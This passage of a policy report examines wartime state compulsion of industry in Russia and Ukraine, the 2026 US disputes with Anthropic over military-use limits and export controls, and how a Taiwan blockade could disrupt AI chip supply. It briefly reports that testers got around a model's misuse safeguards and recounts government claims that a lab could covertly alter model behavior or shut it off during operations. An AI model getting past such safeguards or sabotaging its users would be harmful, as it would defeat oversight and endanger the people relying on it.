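- set rules for overtime, night work, weekends and leave at particular firms
- draw on state reserves and start up production capacity kept for a mobilization.

Russia's ban on refusing contracts resembles the American system of priority-rated orders, but the US Defense Production Act does not let officials cancel workers' holidays. In September 2022 Russia also introduced prison sentences of up to ten years for managers who broke the terms of defense contracts.

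Private Russian companies had good reasons to avoid military work. The state often paid little, and supplying the army risked Western sanctions that could cut a company off from foreign parts and customers. But Russia needed large quantities of ordinary goods, such as tires, uniforms and vehicle parts, from firms that had never depended on the Defense Ministry.

The Russian government also seized property. In April 2023 Putin signed a decree allowing the state to take temporary control of assets belonging to owners from "unfriendly" countries, and that July it took over the Russian businesses of Danone and Carlsberg. Prosecutors also sued Russian owners, often over privatizations from the 1990s or alleged corruption. The Moscow law firm NSP estimated that assets worth 3.9 trillion rubles, about $50 billion, were seized in the three years to mid-2025. Many of these companies had no military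 use, and much of the campaign just moved property to the state or to more loyal owners.

### Yandex and the programmers who left

Yandex ran Russia's main search engine and employed some of the country's best AI researchers. Its parent company was Dutch and its shares traded in New York. Since 2019 a foundation set up to protect Russian interests had been able to block the sale of large stakes, so the state already had indirect influence. In September 2022 Yandex sold its news service and home page to VK, a state-linked competitor, so Yandex no longer had to make politically dangerous decisions about what Russians read.

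In July 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent completed the sale of its Russian business to a group of Russian managers and investors for about $5.4 billion. Russian rules required owners from countries it deemed "unfriendly" to sell for no more than half of market value. Sanctions had made foreign ownership unworkable, and Moscow set the terms of the owners' exit without ever seizing the company.

Russia kept the businesses that had brought in more than 95 percent of Yandex's revenue. Yandex's Dutch parent company kept about 1,300 employees and a data center in Finland, and renamed itself Nebius. It now rents AI computing to customers such as Microsoft and Meta.

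Many other technology workers left on their own. An industry association estimated in March 2022 that 50,000 to 70,000 had already gone. In December the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000, or 10 percent of the workforce at technology companies, had left that year and not returned. He added that about 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies, which makes the loss smaller than it looks, though he had an interest in playing it down. The researcher Johannes Wachs tracked departures through the locations that programmers list on the code-sharing site GitHub. By November 2022, 11.1 percent of the active developers in Russia had listed a new country, compared with 2.8 percent in nearby countries not directly involved in the war.

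Moscow tried to keep technology workers in Russia by offering benefits. In March 2022 it exempted technology companies from profit tax and offered their employees cheap mortgages and deferral of military service. When it called up 300,000 reservists in September, it exempted many technology workers. By contrast, within the same few months it made it illegal for factories to refuse military work.

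### What led to compulsion

Both governments mostly used compulsion where the valuable assets were physical and could not leave. A refinery or an engine plant keeps most of its value under new managers, but a software team may not. Compulsion also depended on the owner, as Ukraine seized plants whose owners it distrusted and Russia took over companies whose owners had become foreign enemies or domestic rivals. A company's refusal to take an order was by itself a weaker motive for compulsion, at least in Ukraine, because another drone maker would usually take it.

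A frontier lab has fixed data centers and researchers who can move. There are only a few such labs, so if one refused to cooperate, a government could not replace it as easily as Ukraine could replace a drone maker.

Neither Ukraine nor Russia had a frontier AI lab, so neither had to decide what to do with one. The United States had frontier labs and SpaceX, but it was not fighting in the war. It could leave the question of who controlled Starshield unanswered for weeks because the drones being lost were not American.

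## The United States in 2026: the Iran war and the orders to Anthropic

The United States went to war on February 28, 2026, when American and Israeli forces attacked Iran. That year the government also cut off Anthropic after the AI lab refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. It later barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's newest models. The war used up missiles, and President Trump turned to the Defense Production Act to replace them. The war did not cause either dispute with Anthropic, but it affected how one of them went in court.

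### Claude's place in classified systems

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to special versions, called Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partner companies. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. Pentagon security officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

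Anthropic let these customers use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, which it did not allow ordinary customers to do. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. These two limits existed only in the contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

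In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The disagreement was months old when the Iran war began.

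### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth might designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on February 26. In a social media post the next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google both have Pentagon contracts and supply Anthropic with computing power. Taken literally, his statement would have cut Anthropic off from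 most of that power without the government seizing any chips.

The attack on Iran came the following day. The phase-out period let the Pentagon keep using Claude in the first months of the war. According to Fox News, the military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said humans made the final decisions. Trump had threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. That threat was closer to wartime compulsion than the designation was, but Amodei had already offered several times to help with a handover.

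The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, and it probably had little reason to. An order to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms would have raised the untested question of whether the act lets the government make a firm change its product, while the designation needed only a finding by Hegseth. The Pentagon also had other suppliers.

### What rival labs did

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that it would add technical safeguards. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked.

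Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting it, though in a personal capacity. Their employers' willingness to sell mattered more to the Pentagon. As with Ukraine's drone makers, the government could buy from someone else. The threat to Anthropic also showed the other labs what could happen to them if they refused.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

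The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarizes its argument that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The Pentagon made a similar argument and also made more specific accusations.

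| Issue | Government's case | Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | A supplier should not restrict the military beyond what the law does | The military makes military decisions, but a supplier need not sell for uses it considers unsafe |
| Interference with Claude | Anthropic could build unwanted behavior into a new version | It can't alter or shut down a model the Pentagon has installed, and the Pentagon tests every new version |
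| A veto over operations | At a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic suggested that officials would have to call it for exceptions to its limits | It never tried to restrict particular operations |
| A military operation abroad | An executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in it | This was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection |

The operation in the last row was reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, so this part of the quarrel also came before the Iran war.

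The government's argument about interference changed during the case. On March 17 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, told Lin's court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. The second version is more plausible, because a lab shapes how each new model behaves and testing might miss a subtle change. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the argument depended on distrust of Anthropic in particular.

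### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3 under two laws. Anthropic sued over both designations on March 9 and has so far won one case and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 of the defense procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by any person |
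| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation lawful, September 25, by two votes to one |

Lin blocked the first designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders on March 26, and made a final ruling in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that no law let Hegseth order defense contractors to boycott the company.

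Part of Lin's evidence was that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. The email is the strongest evidence against the government. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is weaker, because a government can need a supplier it distrusts, although it would be unlikely to want to force delivery of software it expected to be sabotaged.

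The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second designation. The majority read the 2018 law as covering a supplier that might limit what its product does for the government. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the majority wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no "kill switch", but pointed out that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

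The two laws define risk differently, so the rulings don't formally conflict on that point, but the judges disagree about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government acted because of what Anthropic said in public, while the majority in Washington concluded that it acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term.

The Iran war had its clearest effect on this second case. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war gave the judges a reason to leave the designation in force for another five and a half months before they ruled on its legality,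 though it had not caused the designation.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott and from Trump's order to other agencies. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

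Neither ruling is likely to be final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. Anthropic asked the appeals court in Washington on October 13 to reconsider its decision, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

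### The directive of June 12

The second dispute involved a different department and a different concern. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards against misuse, including for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to a limited group. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing the release then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted US officials.

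On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to this. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless and had not taken the government's concerns seriously. A source close to the company replied that officials had called without giving details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government published no evidence, so it is hard to judge who was right. Neither side mentioned Iran, and a flaw that exposed hacking tools to the public would have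 worried officials in peacetime too.

#### How export controls reached an AI model

Export controls require a company to get a government license before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department usually sets them by publishing lists of controlled items and destinations. It can also privately send one company an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once and requires a license for a particular product. In August 2022 the department used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China.

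Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

The directive stretched these rules, because Anthropic's customers use the model over the internet and don't receive a copy of it. The Commerce Department had generally treated such remote use as a service, not an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented to extend the controls to AI models and to providing access to them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

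Anthropic did not challenge that reading in court. A challenge would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from ordinary lawsuits over agency action. The act is permanent and requires no declaration of war or emergency.

#### Why Anthropic shut both models off for everyone

The directive did not ban Americans from using either model, but Anthropic disabled both for all customers on June 12 because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones. A login does not show a person's nationality, and many people use Claude without logging in because companies build it into their own sales software, coding tools and automated agents. An American company that passed a Canadian engineer's request to Fable 5 might have broken the rules without knowing it. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

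An order about foreigners thus took a product off the American market within hours. At least temporarily, the Commerce Department gained the same control over the release of Fable 5 that a licensing law would have given it, though Congress had passed no such law.

#### The terms of its return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and met officials, in person or online, almost every day. On June 26 the Commerce Department let it restore Mythos 5 for selected organizations. Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards for assessing AI model security. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access began to return the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the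 model’s return*.

The license requirement had lasted 18 days, but Anthropic's commitments remained, and so did the department's claim that it can control access to a model by letter. The Cairo Review described reports that AI executives now believed the government expected early access to their advanced models and constant consultation about major launches. No published rule requires this, but labs may comply anyway after seeing a rival lose its best product for almost three weeks.

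Foreign customers also learned how easily they could lose access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. It recommends that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers, as a backup. That would have helped in June, though the best open-weight model was still well behind the best closed ones on tests of cyber skills.

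### Economic emergency powers

In a war over Taiwan, a president might also try to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that authorizes most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. The June letter did not require IEEPA, because export controls now have their own permanent statute. Before 2018, presidents had often used IEEPA to keep the controls in force when the older export law lapsed.

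On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, which Trump had used it to impose on most of the world. The decision did not affect the president's power under the act to block transactions, so a president could still forbid American labs to serve Chinese customers. But it suggests that the justices will not read broad emergency powers into vague wording, including in old laws that a president might try to use on AI.

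IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. An AI lab could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too.

IEEPA would be of little use for taking over an American lab. If the United States is fighting or has been attacked, the law lets the president confiscate property belonging to foreigners who took part in the hostilities. That might cover a data center owned by a Chinese company, but it would not cover one owned by Microsoft.

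### Production powers for missiles

On June 16, four days after the letter to Anthropic, The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported that Trump had invoked the Defense Production Act to rebuild munitions stocks. The war with Iran had strained American reserves, especially of the interceptor missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and drones, so in this case the war did cause the government to use an emergency power over industry.

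Even this was a mild use of the act, since Trump made his finding under the section on voluntary agreements among competitors. Missile makers lacked capacity, but they already depend on the Pentagon for most of their sales, so the government had no need to seize their factories.

| | Missile makers | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | More output | Fewer limits on military use | Less public access |
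| Law it used | Defense Production Act | Procurement law | Export controls |
| Role of the Iran war | It caused the shortage | None in the decision; some in the court case | None apparent |

The Defense Production Act is designed to increase the supply of goods and services or speed up their delivery. It suited the government's need for missiles in June 2026 but was a poor fit for its demands on Anthropic, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms, while the Commerce Department wanted fewer people to use Fable 5.

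The Iran war is weak evidence about what Washington would do if it ran out of AI chips, because Iran is not a great power and the war did not cut off Taiwan's factories or leave the Pentagon short of compute. If a war over Taiwan did both, the government would have the same reason to use the act for chips as it had for interceptors, since it would be short of them. Claude's terms of use raised a different issue, control over who may use a model and for what, and officials have now found laws for that purpose that work without a war.

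### The law in December 2026

Trump's executive order of June 2 is the main federal policy on the release of frontier models. The White House withdrew an earlier version in late May after disagreements within the administration. The final order rejects licensing and creates a voluntary process in which a lab can give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release. Officials test the model under classified conditions and promise confidentiality.

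Ten days later the Commerce Department required a license for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fox Business, officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the order. A voluntary process looks less voluntary when the same government can take a model offline by sending a letter. But Anthropic's experience might also persuade other labs that early testing is in their interest.

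Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
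| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a lab releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside labs, makes developers liable for some of their models' actions, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

These bills would make wartime control easier, although they address dangerous models rather than military supply and none would be a natural basis for rationing compute. Evaluators already working inside a lab would know what it had and who ran it, and a regulator that could block a release for safety reasons would have a strong bargaining position when the Pentagon wanted something. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, too late for a crisis in 2027. A separate draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn goes further and, as The Cairo Review notes, mentions "potential nationalization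 or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence.

The annual defense bill is a more likely place for mobilization powers, because Congress passes one almost every year. In July, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described the House and Senate versions of the 2027 bill as largely an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Lawmakers had clashed with the Pentagon over the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers. The proposal most relevant to mobilization was the Defense Production Act rewrite, which included a time limit on civilian rationing and which sponsors wanted in June to attach to the defense bill.

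## A quarantine or blockade of Taiwan short of war

China could restrict Taiwan's trade without invading. Unlike the Iran war, this would directly threaten the supply of AI chips, and the US government could respond with most of the domestic powers it would have in a war. How extensively it used them would depend on how long chip shipments stopped, and the mildest restrictions might not stop them at all.

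### Coast guard or navy

In a quarantine, China's coast guard and customs officers would make ships follow Chinese rules to reach Taiwan, while in a blockade, China's armed forces would try to cut off most of the traffic. This distinction follows *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, a 2024 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization.

A blockade is an act of war, but China would present a quarantine as ordinary customs enforcement in its own territory, a claim that Taiwan rejects. The distinction matters less in American law. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 lists "boycotts or embargoes" among the kinds of coercion that would be of "grave concern" to the United States, but it doesn't oblige the country to fight over a quarantine or a blockade.

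In the study's limited scenario, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" aimed at one main port. Cargo ships and tankers must file declarations with Chinese authorities, and 48 hours later the coast guard starts boarding ships that have not complied. Shipping companies that refuse face fines or loss of access to the Chinese market. The navy stays nearby to discourage interference. If most companies comply, China begins to wind the operation down after about a week. The full version is much larger and lasts more than two weeks. China does not try to seal off the island in either version.

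A foreign government would find it hard to justify firing on a coast guard ship that was checking paperwork. When CSIS surveyed experts, only 13 percent of the Americans and 9 percent of the Taiwanese were "completely confident" that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine. They were less skeptical that it would intervene against a blockade or an invasion.

### The Strait in late 2026

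On December 29 and 30, 2025, China's armed forces rehearsed isolating Taiwan in an exercise called Justice Mission 2025. According to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026), their announced aims included "blockading key ports and territory". The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that the forces relied on navy and coast guard ships and practiced keeping foreign forces away. *Creeping Closer*, by Reed, Connell and Walberg, calls it the most significant of five rounds of joint exercises since 2022. Chinese state media described the exercise as partly a response to an $11.1 billion American arms package.

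Chinese pressure on Taiwan shifted from the air to the sea in 2026. Zhang (2026) reported in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* that Chinese military flights near the island fell to a three-year low in the first half of the year while coast guard patrols increased. In June China began "law enforcement" patrols off Taiwan's east coast, which faces the open Pacific. In *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, Connell (2026) counted 72 coast guard incursions by the end of November. Flights rose that month to 294, the most of any month in 2026 but 27 percent fewer than a year earlier.

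The head of Taiwan's National Security Council said China also sent more than 100 vessels into waters near Taiwan and Japan in the fall without announcing an exercise (quoted in Wu and Lai, 2026, *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*). Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, thinks this was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise.

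Taiwan is preparing for both a quarantine and a blockade. In June its president, Lai Ching-te, ordered better coordination with commercial shipping after officials held a tabletop exercise on a Chinese quarantine, according to Focus Taiwan's *Lai orders stronger maritime resilience after China quarantine drill* (2026). In August the navy and coast guard jointly practiced escorting a merchant ship through a blockade for the first time, according to MarineLink's *Taiwan Holds Anti-Blockade Naval Drill* (2026).

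Relations between Washington and Beijing were calmer than the traffic at sea suggested. Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi warned of "great turbulence" if the United States mishandled Taiwan, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). China's state news agency reported that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan's independence (Outlook India, *Trump Xi Taiwan*, 2026). The White House was still holding up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which Trump had called a possible "negotiating chip".

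The 2026 threat assessment by American intelligence agencies found that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan" and have no fixed timeline for unification (quoted in Fox News, 2026). They could still order a quarantine. Hõbepappel (2026), in *Where There Is No Will*, is skeptical of operations larger than a quarantine because Xi has purged so many generals that only two men, Xi included, remain on the commission that commands the armed forces. Those forces also have not yet adopted the joint training that a blockade would require.

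### Published probabilities

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 886 people had answered casens's question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) by about November 2025, and 90 had answered Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023). The other figures come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, which pools forecasters' estimates, from a consultancy report, Continuum Economics' *Taiwan* (2026), and from a small betting market, Polymarket's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?*

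| Forecast | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | About November 2025 | "Full-scale invasion" before 2028 | 10% |
| Metaculus | About November 2025 | "Full-scale blockade" before 2030 | 40% |
| Metaculus | About November 2025 | "Full-scale blockade" before 2035 | 70% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | November 25, 2025 | China's military invades, blockades or attacks the main island within six months | 1% |
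| Continuum Economics | January 13, 2026 | Invasion or full blockade during 2027 | 10% |
| Continuum Economics | January 13, 2026 | Temporary coast guard quarantine of Taiwan or one of its islands during 2027 | 10–20% |
| Polymarket | Undated | Threats or force stop normal foreign commercial traffic at main ports or airports for at least 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 7% |

These forecasts disagree more than they seem to. If the RAND forecasters' 1 percent applied to every six months from November 2025 to the end of 2029, the total would be about 8 percent, while Metaculus gives 40 percent for a blockade alone. Both could be right only if the danger rises steeply after 2026. One reason it might, according to Continuum Economics, is that a quarantine in 2027 could put pressure on voters before Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028. Lai's party, which Beijing considers separatist, did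 well in the local elections of November 28, 2026. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks this makes the party more likely to win in 2028.

A 24-hour closure would settle the Polymarket bet but have almost no effect on AI, so the forecasts' definitions matter as much as their probabilities. None of the forecasts estimates the chance that chips would stop leaving Taiwan for more than three months, which is roughly how long deliveries already on their way could supply the labs.

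### Twenty-six games

CSIS followed its quarantine study with wargames about blockades. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) describes 26 of them, set in 2028. In these games, "blockade" means any attempt to stop shipping, so the mildest are close to what the earlier study called a quarantine.

Each side had four levels of escalation. China could board ships with its coast guard and militia, use submarines and mines, attack ships openly at sea, or fight a wider war. On the other side, Taiwan could defend only its own waters or attack Chinese forces farther out. The United States could then join the fighting around Taiwan, or also strike Chinese forces elsewhere, including on the mainland. The designers fixed both sides' levels in advance in 21 games and let the players choose in the other five. The scenarios covered 20 weeks, according to Defense News (2025), and for each week the designers calculated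 how much cargo arrived and the effect on Taiwan's economy.

In wargames of a Chinese blockade, Taiwan could defeat a campaign by China's coast guard and militia without American forces, but not one by China's military. When the United States stayed out, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40 percent of the ships heading for Taiwan. When it intervened, convoys usually kept the island supplied, but in the most violent games the Americans lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Two of the five free-play games ended with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

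Five games are too few to estimate how often a real blockade would turn into a war, and the players knew that nobody would die. The designers also assumed that Taiwan would resist and that nobody would use nuclear weapons. Still, most players escalated reluctantly, in small steps, because each side treated the other's last move as a provocation.

### Electricity, gas and air freight

Taiwan imports about 97 percent of its energy, so a blockade could stop the chip fabs without damaging them. In war games run by Cancian's team, natural gas ran out after about 10 days, coal after 7 weeks and oil after 20 weeks. The team estimated that electricity production might fall to 20 percent of normal, which would stop all manufacturing, including chipmaking. Taiwan has made itself more vulnerable by replacing coal and nuclear power with gas, which is hard to store.

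The government could keep the fabs running longer by cutting power to other users, but it would have to justify favoring TSMC to voters who lost electricity. Fabs run day and night, and a sudden power cut can ruin wafers still in the machines. The fabs also need imported chemicals and spare parts.

Exporting finished chips would be easier than importing fuel. Cancian found that an airlift could deliver only a small percentage of Taiwan's normal imports, but chips are light and normally leave by air. The earlier worked example had about 10 million H100-equivalents on their way to data centers, or about three months' supply. Even if each were a separate chip weighing a kilogram with its packing, they would fit on 100 freighter flights carrying 100 tonnes each, or about one flight a day over those three months.

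The effect on AI chip exports would depend on whether planes could still leave Taiwan. Both of CSIS's quarantine scenarios restrict only shipping, so chips could keep leaving through Taipei's airport. A blockade would probably close the airspace too. China might not need to shoot at anything to stop flights, because insurers could withdraw cover and airlines can't easily fly without it.

### The cost to the world economy, and the Hormuz comparison

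Bloomberg forecasts that a Chinese air and sea blockade of Taiwan would reduce world GDP by 5 percent, about as much as the financial crisis of 2008–09 or the pandemic, and that a war between the United States and China would reduce it by nearly 10 percent (cited in Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage*, 2026). Bloomberg's economists published similar figures in January 2024, which they produced by combining several models of lost chip supplies, disrupted shipping, sanctions and falling financial markets. The totals depend heavily on how long the crisis lasts and how quickly buyers find substitutes, so they are useful mainly as rough estimates.

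The closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war temporarily disrupted about 20 percent of the world's oil supply, and the International Monetary Fund warned of a possible global recession. Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Fox News that China could disrupt shipping to Taiwan in a similar way with inspections and military drills. Insurers and shipping companies would leave because of the risk, and China would not have to declare anything.

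The Hormuz closure supports the claim that limited interference with shipping can do a lot of economic damage, but it is a poor guide to the damage from losing chips. Governments keep reserves of oil and can buy it from other producers, but nobody keeps a strategic reserve of AI chips, and TSMC has no quick substitute. Chips can also be moved by air, while oil has to travel by sea or pipeline. And because the closure happened during a war the United States was already fighting, it is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a quarantine in peacetime.

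### Ninety days of AI policy

If China blockaded Taiwan by sea and air for 90 days and the United States did not join the fighting, officials in Washington would probably start with measures that cost companies little and add heavier ones as the blockade went on. The dates below are guesses.

| Days | Step | Main legal basis | What the law requires first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Count chips in stock and on order | Defense Production Act, Title VII | No declaration |
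| 5–20 | Ban or license exports of AI chips | Export Control Reform Act | No declaration |
| 10–40 | Press big buyers to share chips or delay purchases | None for informal requests | A presidential finding if competitors want antitrust protection |
| 30–60 | Issue priority-rated orders for defense computing | Defense Production Act, Title I | No declaration |
| 60–90 | Allocate computing across the civilian market | Defense Production Act, Title I | A presidential finding of scarcity and defense need |

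None of these steps requires a declaration of war or any fighting by American forces, but they do depend on Congress continuing to renew the Defense Production Act.

Officials would be tempted to limit exports because foreign customers don't vote in American elections, and Washington was already adding restrictions on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Allies that lost chips they had paid for would object, just when Washington needed their help against the blockade. The Pentagon routinely uses priority-rated orders, but allocation would be the first step to take computing away from civilians across the whole market, and the first that officials would find hard to present as a temporary administrative measure.

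The physical shortage would come late, because chips already in transit would keep arriving for about three months. If Taiwan kept its fabs operating until the coal ran out in week 7 and stored the finished chips, those chips would ship when the blockade ended on day 90 and, with the usual delay, enter service around day 180. Almost no new chips would enter service between those two dates. If computing would otherwise have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, companies would have about 20 percent less of it on day 180 than planned. A second gap would follow, because wafers started after day 90 would take about three months to make and another three to enter service.

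The worst shortage from a 90-day blockade would come after it ended. To allocate chips, officials would have to either act on a forecast during the blockade or impose emergency controls in peacetime, once the shortage arrived. Higher prices could also handle a 20 percent shortfall. Allocation seems likely only if officials expected the blockade to last much longer than 90 days or to turn into a war.

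### Control through rescue

A chip cutoff could also lead AI companies to ask the government for money. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, according to the Reuters article *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. Freymann thinks that losing access to advanced chips could set off a "Lehman Brothers-style cascading event", a reference to the investment bank whose failure in 2008 deepened the financial crisis.

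Companies that had borrowed to house chips that never came would be in the most danger. In an invented example, a data center company has borrowed $6 billion at 9 percent interest for buildings, power equipment and deposits on 100,000 chips, so it owes $540 million a year in interest. It expected to earn about $1.75 billion a year by renting out the chips at $2 an hour each. If only 30,000 chips arrive, it earns about $526 million, which doesn't cover even the interest. Its lenders stop lending to it, and may lend less to similar companies too.

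A shortage would also raise the price of renting chips. At $3 an hour, the same 30,000 chips would earn about $788 million a year, and the company might survive if its contracts let it raise prices. Companies whose data centers were already full would profit from the shortage. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also have large profits from other businesses. Even a lab with less debt than the data center company might need help, because investors pay for a lab's future growth, which a cutoff would delay by years.

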